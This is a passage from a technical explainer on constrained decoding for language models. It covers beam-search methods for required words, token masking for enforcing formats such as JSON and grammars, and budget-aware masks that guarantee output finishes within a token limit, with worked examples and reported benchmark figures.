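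As with NADO, the share of sentences that contain every concept is lower than the coverage. Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that 93.9% of the GPT-2 sentences contained them all, so about one in 16 failed.

The follow-up method, NeuroLogic A\*esque, is designed to include required words that the search would otherwise prune or postpone. It is named after A\*, a search algorithm that ranks partial paths by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. For each candidate, the model generates a short draft of what comes next, for example by taking the most probable token several times. The decoder finds where in the draft a missing phrase would be most probable and adds a multiple of that log-probability to the candidate's score. In the paper's example, "summer" is the likelier next word, but the decoder ranks "winter" higher because the required word "snow" is more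 probable after it. Drafts of five to seven tokens worked best, and longer ones made the results worse.

Looking ahead helped most when the model had no training on the task, raising GPT-2's BLEU-4 score from 24.7 to 28.6 and its coverage from 96.7% to 97.1%. But it can be very slow in that setting. Zhang and colleagues measured about eight to ten minutes per sentence on one A100 GPU, compared with roughly ten seconds for a model trained on the task.

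The published success rates for A\*esque differ. The 98.8% comes from a table in the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, and *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) repeats it. The 2023 paper gives 97.9% for sentences with every concept, and the original A\*esque paper reports only coverage, at 97.6–97.8% for trained models. The share of complete sentences cannot exceed average coverage, because a complete sentence has a coverage of 100%. The figures must therefore come from different runs or from programs that recognise word forms differently, so a difference of one percentage point between two methods on this benchmark means little.

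A\*esque reached 100% coverage on two other tasks, turning tables into text and writing questions from keywords. But it keeps NeuroLogic's pruning and grouping, so it can still miss required words in the same way.

### Where the guarantee is lost

Lu and colleagues write that NeuroLogic "ensures the satisfaction of given constraints". But the penalty that replaces the hard condition is only a soft preference:

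maximize a(y) − λ′ × (number of unsatisfied clauses)

An enormous λ′ would not change much, because a penalty can only rank the texts that the search has found.

The search can lose every valid text when it prunes by likelihood. In step 3 of the example, "The dog loved snow" was the fifth most probable candidate, and α was 5. With α = 4, the search would drop it and keep "The dog loved the" and "The man walked his". If these end as "The dog loved the park." and "The man walked his dog.", each satisfies only two of the three clauses. Dynamic beam allocation avoids this loss by always considering the missing words. Even without such pruning, a small beam can lose every valid text, because there can be far more possible groups than slots.

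NeuroLogic can then return invalid text, because its final step picks the best hypothesis among those with the most satisfied clauses. If the most is two out of three, it returns a sentence without "snow". *Large Language Model Meets Constraint Propagation* (2025) also concludes that neither version inherently guarantees the constraint. A final check like ChopChop's would make NeuroLogic sound, but the GPT-2 version would then have given no answer for about 6% of CommonGen inputs.

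Bans work better than requirements, because pruning removes a candidate as soon as it contains a banned phrase. In a recipe test that banned every ingredient not on a given list, NeuroLogic reduced extra ingredients from 14.3% to 0.6% of the number listed, but its recipes included only 95.8% of the required ingredients.

### When separate beams return only valid text

Constrained beam search is sound if the decoder takes its output only from the beams of accepting states and returns nothing when those beams contain no finished text. The limited beam size can then make the search miss a better sentence, but it can't make it return an invalid one. Grid beam search is also sound if it outputs only finished texts from the top group.

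The automaton also has to match the condition token by token. A required word may be several tokens long, and those tokens may also begin a different word. Zhang and colleagues therefore required a space, a comma or the end of the text after every keyword in their decoder.

Papay and Klinger argue that the decoder will find candidates that satisfy all the constraints. Any prefix that can still succeed has a next token that brings it one step closer to acceptance. The extended prefix enters a beam for prefixes at that stage. A more probable prefix may displace it there, but that prefix is just as far along, so the search must eventually fill an accepting beam.

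This argument assumes that the decoder considers every token that could bring a prefix closer to acceptance, and that the model gives those tokens a positive probability. Applying a top-k cut-off before the search could break both assumptions. The token limit must also leave room for a valid text and its end-of-text token. Hokamp and Liu's grid excludes prefixes that need more required tokens than the remaining length allows, but it doesn't reserve a place for the end-of-text token. Even with enough room, finished texts need protected slots in the accepting beam, or more probable unfinished texts can push them out. The decoder can enforce the token limit exactly by using a table of each state's distance from acceptance.

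In published tests, even the methods with separate beams score below 100%. Lu, Welleck and colleagues measured 97.6% coverage for constrained beam search on CommonGen and 91.6% on the table-to-text task. In a translation test, dynamic beam allocation used only 82.0% of the required terms. A correct implementation that returned only accepted texts would score 100%, unless the decoder and the checking program used different rules for what counts as a match. Such a difference could plausibly explain a gap of two or three points, but the 18-point gap looks more like the result of the decoder returning texts before they had met the constraint.

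## How does masking forbidden tokens enforce a format?

Beam search fits required words into a sentence by comparing many prefixes. Enforcing a data format is simpler because a format restricts what can come next at every point in the text. A decoder can keep a single prefix and, before choosing each token, remove the ones that would break the format. Most tools for structured output rely on this method, called local masking.

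### The masking loop

The decoder runs the constraint's finite automaton alongside the model. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, set out the basic loop, which in slightly more detail goes like this:

1. The model computes a score for every token, given the prefix.
2. The decoder takes the automaton's current state and finds every token after which some valid completion still exists. The end-of-text token qualifies only if the automaton is in an accepting state.
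3. The decoder sets all other scores to minus infinity, so that softmax divides the whole probability among the tokens that remain.
4. The decoder samples a token, adds it to the prefix and moves the automaton to the state that the token leads to.

Dang and colleagues define the mask in step 2 as removing a token only if no valid text of any length begins with the text so far followed by that token.

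Suppose a program needs a JSON object with one integer field, so the text must be `{"x":`, then one or more digits, then `}`. The user has asked how many dogs pulled a sled, and the answer is 12. With invented probabilities, and leaving out improbable tokens, decoding might go as follows:

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After the mask | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Sure` 0.60; `{"` 0.30; `{` 0.06 | `{"` 0.83; `{` 0.17 | `{"` |
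| `{"` | `dogs` 0.55; `x` 0.40 | `x` 1.00 | `x` |
| `{"x` | `":` 0.90; `"` 0.08 | `":` 0.92; `"` 0.08 | `":` |
| `{"x":` | `"` 0.50; `12` 0.40; `1` 0.05 | `12` 0.89; `1` 0.11 | `12` |
| `{"x":12` | `}` 0.80; `,` 0.15; `0` 0.02 | `}` 0.98; `0` 0.02 | `}` |
| `{"x":12}` | (line break) 0.50; (end of text) 0.45 | (end of text) 1.00 | (end of text) |

Without the mask, the model would probably have started with "Sure". It would also have given higher probability to naming the field "dogs" and writing the number as a quoted string. At each step, the mask preserves the relative odds of the allowed tokens, so `{"` is five times as likely as `{` both before and after masking. But sampling this way usually doesn't produce the target distribution over whole texts.

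Top-k and top-p sampling, which drop improbable tokens, have to come after the mask. In the first row, top-p sampling with p = 0.5 keeps only "Sure", which has probability 0.60. If the mask comes next, it removes "Sure" too, and the decoder has nothing left to sample. Applying the mask first leaves `{"` at 0.83 and `{` at 0.17, and top-p sampling then keeps `{"`. Koo and colleagues' algorithm also sets the forbidden scores to minus infinity before it calls the sampler. Top-k and top-p sampling can't break the format after the mask because they choose only from legal tokens.

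### From characters to tokens

Developers usually write a constraint as a rule about characters, such as a regular expression (a pattern for matching text). But the model outputs tokens, whose boundaries often don't match those of the format. In the table, for example, the token `":` contains both the quotation mark that ends the field's name and the colon that separates the name from the value.

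To test a token, the decoder feeds its characters to the automaton one at a time. The token is legal if the automaton has a transition for every character and can still reach an accepting state after the last one. Koo and colleagues do this for the whole vocabulary in advance. They use a transducer, an automaton that also writes output, to convert tokens into characters, and connect its output to the automaton for the constraint. The result is an automaton that reads tokens directly.

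Their example is a pattern that requires "foo" one or more times and then "d". The new automaton accepts the single token "food", which covers both parts of the pattern. It also accepts "foo" either as one token or as "f" followed by "oo". However, the decoder can only produce text that can be built from tokens in the vocabulary. If a pattern allows hexadecimal numbers but the tokens cover only the digits 0 to 9, the decoder can never write the letters A to F.

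Whole-word matching also complicates bans. A ban on "cat" must allow the token "cat", because the word may turn out to be "category". The mask then removes spaces, punctuation and the end-of-text token, so the word has to continue. If the sentence was about the animal, the model will probably pick "s", producing "cats", which satisfies the formula.

A string can be split into tokens in several ways, but the tokenizer, the program that prepares text for the model, normally produces only one. The model is trained on that standard split, and an unusual one can make its predictions worse. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026), a study of prompts that stop in the middle of a token, gives the example "processin". The tokenizer encodes "processing" as a single token, so the training data hardly ever contain the tokens for "processin" followed by "g". As a result, the model assigns too low a probability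 to "g", the obvious continuation.

Engines such as Outlines, XGrammar and llguidance accept any split of a valid text into tokens, and the model's probabilities determine which split is used. Allowing every split often doesn't change the output. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) compares a decoder that allows every split with one that allows only one fixed split for each value. With greedy decoding on Qwen3-8B, the two produced identical tokens in all 400 samples.

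The exceptions can add many tokens. In a case from *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026), greedy decoding chose a single space over the standard token by a score margin of 0.25. It then continued in small pieces, splitting "house" into "h", "ous" and "e", and used about 40% more tokens in total. The output was still valid because both splits spell valid text.

### Nested formats

For formats with unlimited nesting, such as JSON lists inside lists, developers replace the finite automaton with a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to each other and to themselves. A very small one has a single rule:

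value = a number, or `[` followed by a value and `]`

This allows `3`, `[3]`, `[[3]]` and so on. To follow it, the decoder uses a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack (a list that grows and shrinks only at one end). Each `[` adds an entry that records where to resume, and each `]` removes one. The text can end only when the number is complete and the stack is empty.

After `[[3`, the stack holds two entries, so the tokens `]` and `]]` are legal and `]]]` is not. After `[3`, the stack holds one entry, so `]]` is illegal too. The automaton is at the same place in the rule in both cases, and only the stack differs.

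Some grammars allow several readings of the same prefix. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) keeps a separate stack for each reading and allows a token if any stack allows it. Koo and colleagues' system handles only grammars for which one stack is enough, and reports an error for others. The grammars it handles cover the syntax of most programming languages.

Parsing a programming language usually takes two stages. A lexer groups characters into units such as numbers, names and operators, and a parser checks their order. One token may contain part of a unit or several units at once, so the decoder has to work out which sequences of units each token could begin. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports that earlier methods took either more than a second per token to do this or more than half an hour to prepare each grammar.

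The GreatGramma system first builds a table of the sequences that each token can produce from each state of the lexer. During decoding, it only checks which of those sequences the parser would accept. Preparation was about 18 times as fast as with a comparable earlier tool, and computing each mask took 5 to 32 milliseconds.

### Computing the mask quickly

Even 5 milliseconds per mask is slow by current standards. A mask has to cover the whole vocabulary, which is about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 and 248,000 for Qwen3.5. When Dong and colleagues tested every token at every step against a JSON grammar, each mask took 66 milliseconds to compute. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs only about 6 milliseconds per token on a fast GPU, so testing every token would take up most of the running time.

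One remedy is to find the legal tokens before decoding starts. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023), the paper behind Outlines, proposes an index that lists the legal tokens for each state of the automaton. The engine then looks them up during decoding, but such tables can become large. In *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, Asadulaev (2026) calculates that a full table of next states for Qwen3.5 takes 77 megabytes for an automaton with 104 states and 1.5 gigabytes for one with 1,970. A grammar with unlimited nesting can't have a complete table, because there are infinitely many possible stacks.

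XGrammar checks most tokens in advance, because whether they are legal doesn't depend on the rest of the stack. After `[[3`, another digit is legal and a letter is illegal, whatever the stack holds. Only tokens such as `]]` must be checked against the stack. XGrammar stores the advance results for each position in the grammar. With JSON and Llama 3.1, that left 1,134 tokens to check during decoding. Dong and colleagues cut this to 120 by also working out in advance what text can follow each rule.

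XGrammar also computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, since both need only the prefix. Computing a mask for JSON took less than 40 microseconds. In a test with JSON schemas, enforcing the constraint raised the total time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds for a single request, and from 9.0 to 9.2 milliseconds for 16 requests at once.

Preparing a grammar is a bigger problem when the format changes with every request, as it does for AI agents that receive different sets of tools. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 requests, each with 100 randomly chosen tools. No complete grammar recurred, but about 80% of the parts did. Their system, XGrammar-2, therefore reuses parts across grammars and postpones much of the remaining work until decoding reaches it. It prepared a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, while XGrammar took more than 1,000. Its total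 time in a function-calling test stayed within 6% of unconstrained decoding.

llguidance, which Microsoft Research developed, prepares very little and computes each mask when the decoder needs it. It stores the vocabulary as a prefix tree, so a single illegal character rules out every token on that branch. A fast lexer settles most of the checks, and the slower parser takes part in only 0.1–1% of them. Its developers report an average start-up time of 2 milliseconds, and the llguidance documentation gives about 50 microseconds per token for a vocabulary of 128,000.

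Speed depends heavily on the grammar, though. Li and colleagues measured about 250 microseconds per token for llguidance on one tool-calling format and more than 1,000 on another. *GRID* (2026) reports medians of only 6.6 microseconds for llguidance and 3.6 for its own engine on part of the SQL database language, with GPT-2's tokenizer. Some steps were much slower, with 90th-percentile times of 224 microseconds for llguidance and 80 for GRID's engine.

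A list of permitted answers is a simpler constraint, but the list can be enormous. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Katsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube recommendation model that writes a video's identifier as a short series of tokens and may name only videos from a list of 20 million recent ones. Storing the list as a prefix tree on the CPU doubled the running time in early experiments. Storing the tree as a matrix on the same chip as the model reduced the added time to 0.033 milliseconds per step, or 0.25% of the running time.

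### Text that the format forces

In the JSON example, the characters `x":` have to follow `{"`, so the engine can add them itself. llguidance offers this as an option called fast-forward tokens. According to the llguidance programming guide, one turn of the loop can then return more than one token.

The model still has to process the forced tokens before it can continue, but it can process several in one run. On a laptop, a run spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so a few extra tokens lengthen it only slightly. Asadulaev found that a run over eight tokens took only 1.6 times as long as a run over one.

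Asadulaev's engine, from October 2026, combines forced text with a mask that the GPU computes at every step. The GPU tests all the tokens in parallel by following their characters through the automaton. This takes 7 to 18 microseconds and needs no table. On an Apple M2 Pro laptop, the engine and llguidance each extracted data from six texts into JSON:

| Engine | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
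| llguidance, masks only | 3.34 s | 6.08 s |
| llguidance, with fast-forward tokens | 2.41 s | 4.59 s |
| Asadulaev's engine | 1.89 s | 3.89 s |

With the smaller model, the new engine needed 226 model runs, and llguidance with masks only needed 343. Each run also took 8.3 milliseconds instead of 9.7, because the GPU didn't have to wait for the CPU. Both engines extracted all 45 facts correctly. The test covers one laptop and one family of models. The gain from forced text shrinks on a server that processes many requests together, and it disappeared in Asadulaev's own test with 16 parallel requests.

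An engine that writes text itself must also choose how to split that text into tokens, and Asadulaev's engine uses the tokenizer's own split. Tokenizers first cut text into blocks such as words, numbers and runs of punctuation, and later text can change only the last block. The engine therefore holds that block back unless a quick test shows that it is final. When Asadulaev let the engine use any valid split, agreement with the model's unconstrained answers fell from 0.95 to 0.93. In one case, an unusual split led the model to write "Just-Luc Moreau" instead of "Jean-Luc Moreau".

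The engine in *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* also inserts forced text using the standard split into tokens. The model then chooses the values after a different series of tokens than under ordinary masking, so the output can differ.

### Why masking does little for required words

Masking works well for formats because only a few tokens are legal at most of the points where the format matters. A required word, however, can appear almost anywhere. Suppose the only constraint is that the text must contain "snow". The text could begin "The dog slept on the sofa", or nearly any other way, and still mention snow in a later sentence. The mask therefore removes almost nothing except the end-of-text token, which it forbids until "snow" has appeared.

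This keeps the text going without steering it towards snow. Suppose that after "The dog slept." the model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.95, "It" 0.03 and "The" 0.02. Masking the end-of-text token rescales the other two to 0.60 and 0.40. The model starts another sentence about the dog, and "snow" is no more likely relative to the other words than before. If each new sentence had a 1% chance of mentioning snow, the text would need 100 more sentences on average to mention it.

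For the constraint (snow or snowy) and (dog or dogs) and not cat, the mask blocks "cat" throughout the text but enforces the two requirements only at the end, by preventing the text from ending before both are met. Dynamic beam allocation also prevents an early ending, but it tries the missing words at every step. Masking can enforce a required word directly if the format gives it a fixed place, such as a JSON field whose only permitted value is "snow".

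### What masking guarantees

Suppose at least one valid text exists and the mask is exact, meaning it removes every token that leads to a dead end and no others. The empty prefix can then be completed into a valid text, and so can every prefix the mask allows after it, so the decoder always has at least one legal token. The end-of-text token is legal only after a valid text, so every output that ends with it is valid, whatever probabilities the model assigns.

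In practice, masking often raises the share of correctly formatted outputs to 100%. XGrammar raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's function calls that were syntactically correct from 62% to 100%. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, turned web service specifications into regular expressions. Masks based on these expressions eliminated illegal addresses, request methods and arguments from the code that models wrote to call those services.

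The argument assumes an exact mask, but real engines contain mistakes. Park and colleagues found existing tools that masked legal tokens or never finished preparing simple grammars. If a mask is too strict, the output is still valid, but the model can't write some valid texts. Biagiola and colleagues found that constraints that left out part of a language's syntax reduced the share of functionally correct outputs by up to 97%. If a mask is too loose, the model can write invalid text, which breaks the guarantee.

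Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, wrote a version of GreatGramma's checker and used the proof checker Lean to prove that it is exact. After any prefix that can be completed, the checker allows an ordinary token exactly when a valid completion remains, and it allows the end-of-text token exactly when the text is already valid.

Writing the proof revealed a mistake in GreatGramma's published design. For a pattern that requires "ab" any number of times and then "a", the design could let the text end after "ab", without the final "a". The proof covers a corrected version of the design.

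The theorem requires that every single character also be a token, and that the grammar have a separator, such as a line break, that can go between any two units without changing the meaning. Python and YAML may not meet the second condition, because whitespace carries meaning in both. The proved checker also includes a search that can take exponential time, which Bhat and colleagues accepted to keep the proof clear. Their result confirms the method but does not cover the faster engines that most developers use.

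Even an exact mask doesn't guarantee valid output if generation stops before the end-of-text token. In the JSON example, another digit is allowed after every digit, so the model could keep writing digits until the token budget runs out. The output might be `{"x":121212`, which is not valid JSON, although a single `}` would have completed it. Dang and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, Outlines, XGrammar and OpenAI's API all have this problem.

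## How can a decoder be sure to finish within its token limit?

A local mask guarantees that a valid ending exists, but that ending may be longer than the remaining token budget. Suppose the limit is eight tokens, each bracket is one token, and the decoder uses the small grammar in which a value is either a number or another value in square brackets. A model that keeps choosing `[` reaches the limit at `[[[[[[[[`. The mask allows every one of these brackets because the text so far can always be extended to something valid. The shortest valid ending is now a digit and eight closing brackets, which takes nine more tokens, and the decoder has none left.

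Dang and colleagues measured how often the limit causes failures in function calls. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,000 requests with a limit of 128 tokens each, and the decoder ran several samples, called particles, in parallel for each request. With a local mask, 95.26% of the JSON outputs satisfied the constraint with four particles and 95.40% with sixteen. A mask that takes the limit into account reached 100% in both cases. It was only slightly slower, taking 1.10 times as long as unconstrained generation, compared with 1.08 times for the local mask.

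### Working backward from the limit

This second method is budget-aware masking, which Dang and colleagues call globally constrained decoding (GCD). It removes every token after which no valid ending fits in the remaining budget. To do so, the decoder needs to know which automaton states can still reach acceptance with a given number of tokens left. Call such a state completable. The decoder can work out all of these states before the model writes anything, starting from the end:

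- With 0 tokens left, a state is completable if it is accepting.
- With r tokens left, a state is completable if some token leads from it to a state that is completable with r − 1 left.

A text may be shorter than the limit, so Dang and colleagues pad every text to full length. Once a text is finished, the decoder produces only padding for the remaining steps.

The three-state automaton for "gets cold" makes a small example: "gets" leads from A to B, and "cold" leads from B to the accepting state C, where the automaton stays. If each word is one token and the limit is five, the backward pass gives:

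| Tokens left | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | yes |
| 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |

With one token left, B is completable because "cold" leads to C. A is not, because one word from A leads only to A or B. With two tokens left, A becomes completable because "gets" leads to B, which is completable with one token left.

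Now suppose the model wants to write "it gets very dark outside". A local mask would let it, and the text would reach the limit without the required phrase. With the table, decoding goes differently:

| Text so far | State | Tokens left | Words the mask allows next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | A | 5 | any |
| it | A | 4 | any |
| it gets | B | 3 | any |
| it gets very | A | 2 | "gets" |
| it gets very gets | B | 1 | "cold" |
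| it gets very gets cold | C | 0 | |

The result satisfies the constraint but is terrible English. A state counts as completable if any ending fits, however improbable, so the mask may do nothing until only bad endings are left. P-GCD, a version of the method guided by a hidden Markov model, also considers how probable the endings are, but it takes 3 to 10 times as long as unconstrained generation.

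A short proof shows that the method always succeeds. Suppose the current state is completable with r tokens left, and r is at least 1. Then some sequence of r tokens leads from it to acceptance. After the first of those tokens, the other r − 1 still lead to acceptance, so the next state is also completable. The mask therefore always allows at least one token. Every token it allows leads to a completable state, so the decoder stays in the "yes" cells of the table. When no tokens are left, a completable state is an accepting one, and the text is valid. The proof doesn't depend on probabilities, so it holds for any model and any way of sampling from the allowed tokens.

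It does require the starting state to be completable, meaning that at least one valid text fits within the limit. The decoder can check this before running the model. In the example, with a limit of one token, the table entry for A is "no", so the decoder can immediately report that the request is impossible.

Dang and colleagues run the backward pass as a series of matrix multiplications on the GPU. Their version also accepts nondeterministic automata, which can be far smaller than deterministic ones. With these, a token is allowed if at least one path can still finish in time. Suppose a function has optional arguments x1 to xn and y1 to yn, and a call must include at least one matching pair, such as x3 and y3. A deterministic automaton has to track which arguments have appeared, so its size grows exponentially with n. A nondeterministic one can follow a separate path for each pair, so its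 size grows only linearly. For the SQL constraint in their experiments, the nondeterministic automaton over tokens had 31,858 states, and the program building a deterministic one ran out of memory.

### Intervening as late as possible

If a text may end in any accepting state, the table can be replaced by one number per state: the distance to acceptance, which is the fewest tokens that lead from that state to an accepting one. In the example, the distance is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The decoder allows a token if the distance from the state it leads to is no greater than the number of tokens remaining after that token.

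Asadulaev adapted this rule to an engine that writes forced text itself, where one choice can use up several tokens. For instance, when the model closes the quotation marks after the name "Maria", the format forces `, "age":` next, which takes two more tokens. For each token, the rule therefore counts the token itself, the forced text that follows it, and the distance from the state after that text.

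Asadulaev proves that the output is valid under every limit that leaves room for a valid output, and that no looser mask can guarantee this. The mask removes a token only if every valid ending after it is too long, so a mask that allowed the token would fail with any model that chose it. On the tested schemas, the mask had no effect until the last 17 to 38 tokens before the limit, so outputs that finished earlier were the same with and without it.

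With Qwen3.5-2B and tight limits, all 90 JSON outputs were valid under this rule, compared with 3 of 90 without it. The limits were chosen to be difficult, so the 3 of 90 is weak evidence of how often outputs would be valid without the rule in ordinary use. On recursive schemas, such as trees of nodes, the rule raised the number of valid outputs from 2 to 54 of 61. The theorem doesn't cover recursive schemas, because it applies only to deterministic finite automata and these schemas also need a stack.

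One of the tests shows what happens to the content as the limit shrinks. The model had to extract the details of an event:

| Token limit | Output |
|---|---|
| 320 | Full title and three attendees |
| 48 | One attendee, with the name "Dr." |
| 32 | Empty strings for the venue and city, and an empty list of attendees |
| 40, without the rule | Breaks off inside an attendee's name |

The last output is useless, but a program can detect that it is broken. The output at 32 tokens passes every format check, and a program that reads it may take it to mean that nobody attended. A developer who uses a budget-aware mask should log when the mask starts removing tokens, because the format no longer shows that the model ran short of tokens.

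### Steering a beam toward acceptance

Awkward endings like "it gets very gets cold" arise because the mask acts only when it has to. *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) combines the distance rule with beam search, a method also known as automaton-guided beam search (ABS), to steer the output toward acceptance much earlier.

The user writes the constraint in a logic that can express order in time, such as "this word must come before that one". A program turns it into a deterministic automaton and computes each state's distance to acceptance, counting the tokens that each required word takes. In one example, the text must contain "cat", which takes one token, and "politician", which takes three, before an end-of-text token:

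| Words already in the text | Distance to acceptance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5 |
| "politician" | 2 |
| "cat" | 4 |
| Both | 1 |
| Both, and the text has ended | 0 |
| The text ended too early | infinite |

At each step, the decoder prunes every candidate whose distance is greater than the number of tokens left. This also removes texts that end too early, since no budget covers an infinite distance. It then raises the scores of tokens that bring the text closer to acceptance. Leaving out a tiny correction, the formula is

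new score = α × (best score) + (1 − α) × (own score)

α = α_min + (1 − α_min) × min(1, (distance / tokens left)^γ)

The scores are log-probabilities. Suppose the user sets α_min to 0.25 and γ to 1, and "cat" has appeared, so the distance is 4. Suppose also that the most probable next token scores −0.5 and the first token of "politician" scores −8.5, a probability of about 0.02%.

| Tokens left | α | New score for the first token of "politician" |
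|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.325 | −5.9 |
| 8 | 0.625 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 |

When many tokens remain, the output mostly follows the model's original probabilities. As the limit approaches, the decoder raises the score of a required word that is still missing until it matches the score of the most probable token. After the search, the decoder ranks the surviving texts by their original probabilities, so the raised scores affect only which texts the search explores.

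By the soundness theorem, if the starting distance is within the limit and the decoder applies the pruning rule at every step, the search returns a text that satisfies the constraint whenever one exists. This guarantee comes from the pruning, while the push makes better texts more likely.

The published pseudocode, however, updates the automaton's state only when a word is complete, so the distance doesn't fall while the decoder is partway through one. Suppose "cat" has appeared and four tokens are left, just enough for "politician" and the end-of-text token. After the first token of "politician", three tokens are left, but the distance is still 4. The rule would prune this candidate, even though the constraint requires that word. Collura and colleagues report perfect satisfaction in their tests, so either this case didn't arise or their program differs from the pseudocode. An automaton that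 reads tokens instead of words, like the one Koo and colleagues build, avoids the problem because its state changes within the word.

The method also depends on an automaton of manageable size, and the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula it comes from.

### Formats with a stack

Formats with unlimited nesting make distances harder to compute, because the decoder can't store one for every possible stack.

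*TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) avoids this problem by adding up the tokens needed to complete each item on the parser's stack. It works for LL(1) grammars, which a parser can read from left to right by looking ahead only one unit, such as a number or a bracket, and never going back. JSON has such a grammar. The parser works from the top down, so its stack lists the parts of the text that are still to come. When the parser is partway through a list inside an object, for example, the stack holds the end of the list and the end of the object.

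Before decoding, TruncProof estimates the fewest tokens that each kind of part requires. During decoding, it takes each candidate token and adds the number of tokens needed to finish the current unit, and possibly the one after it, to the estimates for everything left on the stack. If the sum exceeds the remaining budget, the mask removes the candidate. The first number is counted from the current position within a unit, so partly written units don't cause the problem that TRIDENT's pseudocode has.

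The extra work depends mainly on the number of kinds of unit, since TruncProof may have to check every pair of them. JSON has about 15 kinds, or at most 225 pairs, and Python has 94, or at most 8,836 pairs. Searching directly for the shortest ending would take time that grows exponentially with the depth of nesting.

Kato and Tarashima tested the method with older models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 2, and report that it produced valid JSON under strict limits where existing methods almost always failed. A valid output can still be poor if the model uses most of its tokens on the first field, so they also combined the mask with beam search and with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out continuations to the end before choosing a token. Both combinations made the content more accurate.

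### What happens when the distance is too high

TruncProof's sum can overestimate the distance, because one token may cover several units. Suppose the text so far is `{"a":[`, two tokens are left, and the vocabulary contains the token `]}`. The model could write `1` and then `]}`, which fits exactly. But the estimate counts the two closing brackets separately. After `1`, one token would be left and the estimated distance would be 2, so the mask removes `1`. The decoder has to close the empty list and returns `{"a":[]}`.

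This output is valid. In general, an overestimate doesn't threaten validity as long as it is the length of an ending that the decoder can write. If that ending fits, a valid text fits, and each token of the ending lowers the estimate by at least one. An overestimate does rule out some texts that would have fitted, and the decoder may refuse a request because the initial estimate exceeds the limit, even though a shorter valid text exists. An underestimate is much worse, because the decoder may continue until there is no room to finish.

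*Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit et al., 2026) extends the approach to all context-free grammars. Its decoder, SWYB, computes distances in advance for every stack up to a chosen height and computes others as needed. The advance computation took about 0.3 seconds for a typical JSON schema and 3 hours and 40 minutes for SQL with up to three nested queries, but a developer has to run it only once per grammar.

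They illustrate the method with a toy language in which a text consists of balanced parentheses followed by an x. With a limit of three tokens, the choices are:

| Text so far | Tokens left after the next one | `(` | `)` | `x` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 2 | allowed, needs 2 more | illegal | allowed, needs 0 more |
| `(` | 1 | removed, needs 3 more | allowed, needs 1 more | illegal |
| `()` | 0 | removed, needs 2 more | illegal | allowed, needs 0 more |

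A local mask would have allowed `(((`. SWYB keeps two texts in its beam, `x` and `()x`, and returns the second because it scores higher.

For speed, SWYB considers only the model's most probable tokens at each step. This could exclude the only token that leads to a valid ending in time, so the automaton adds candidates, including the first token of a known ending. Collura and colleagues use this to prove that SWYB returns a valid text whenever the distance at the start is within the limit, even with a beam width of one. Otherwise, SWYB reports that it can't certify a completion.

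However, a beam of one greatly reduced accuracy in a test of SQL queries with Llama 3.1 8B. The syntax was always correct, but only 22.1% of the queries returned the right answer, compared with 53.8% for the unconstrained model. When the model's top-ranked token breaks the grammar and the beam has no alternative, the decoder often has to use whatever token the automaton supplies. Using four beams raised accuracy to 60.4%, and promoting tokens that lead toward acceptance brought the best result to 61.1%. The full method took about 10 seconds per query, compared with 0.9 seconds for the unconstrained model.

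### Can a developer just raise the limit?

A generous limit is the obvious alternative, and Collura and colleagues tested it on 100 JSON tasks. The table gives their results for three tools that use local masks, with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Tool | Valid JSON at 120 tokens | At 512 | At 4,096 | Fits the schema at 120 tokens | At 512 | At 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 96% | 98% | 98% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
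| Outlines | 94% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| SynCode | 88% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 83% | 83% |

SWYB's outputs were all valid JSON and all fitted the schema with a limit of only 120 tokens. Across all three models, the earlier methods produced valid JSON about 95–100% of the time once the limit was 512 tokens or more, but only 79–93% of their outputs fitted the schema. Raising the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens changed almost nothing except SynCode's average time per output, which rose from 13 to 114 seconds.

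Collura and colleagues conclude that models decoding with local masks keep opening new structures because nothing steers them toward an ending. That may explain the few outputs that still didn't parse, but it can't explain most of the schema failures. All of SynCode's outputs at 4,096 tokens were complete JSON, yet 17% still broke the schema. An exact mask for the schema would have prevented that at any length, so the constraint SynCode enforced must have been looser than the schema. SWYB used a separate grammar for each schema, which probably accounts for much of its lead in schema compliance.

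The first three columns give the better evidence about limits. Raising the limit from 120 to 512 tokens fixed most of the invalid JSON, so a generous limit is reasonable when a rare failure is acceptable. It still doesn't guarantee that the output will finish, because a model can keep extending a list or a string up to any limit.

### Keeping a complete ending in reserve

For some formats, even a good estimate of the distance to a valid ending is hard to compute. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, works on programs that turn a sentence into a graph of its meaning, written as text. In this notation, "Patient +2" refers to a concept that appears two places later, so the text can't end until that concept appears. The graph must also be connected and contain no cycles. A context-free grammar can't express all of these rules, and the distance depends on every requirement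 the text hasn't yet met.

Zhang's method, accepting-path decoding, never computes the exact distance. It starts with one complete valid text that fits the limit, and from then on it always holds a complete ending for whatever it has written. At each step it does the following:

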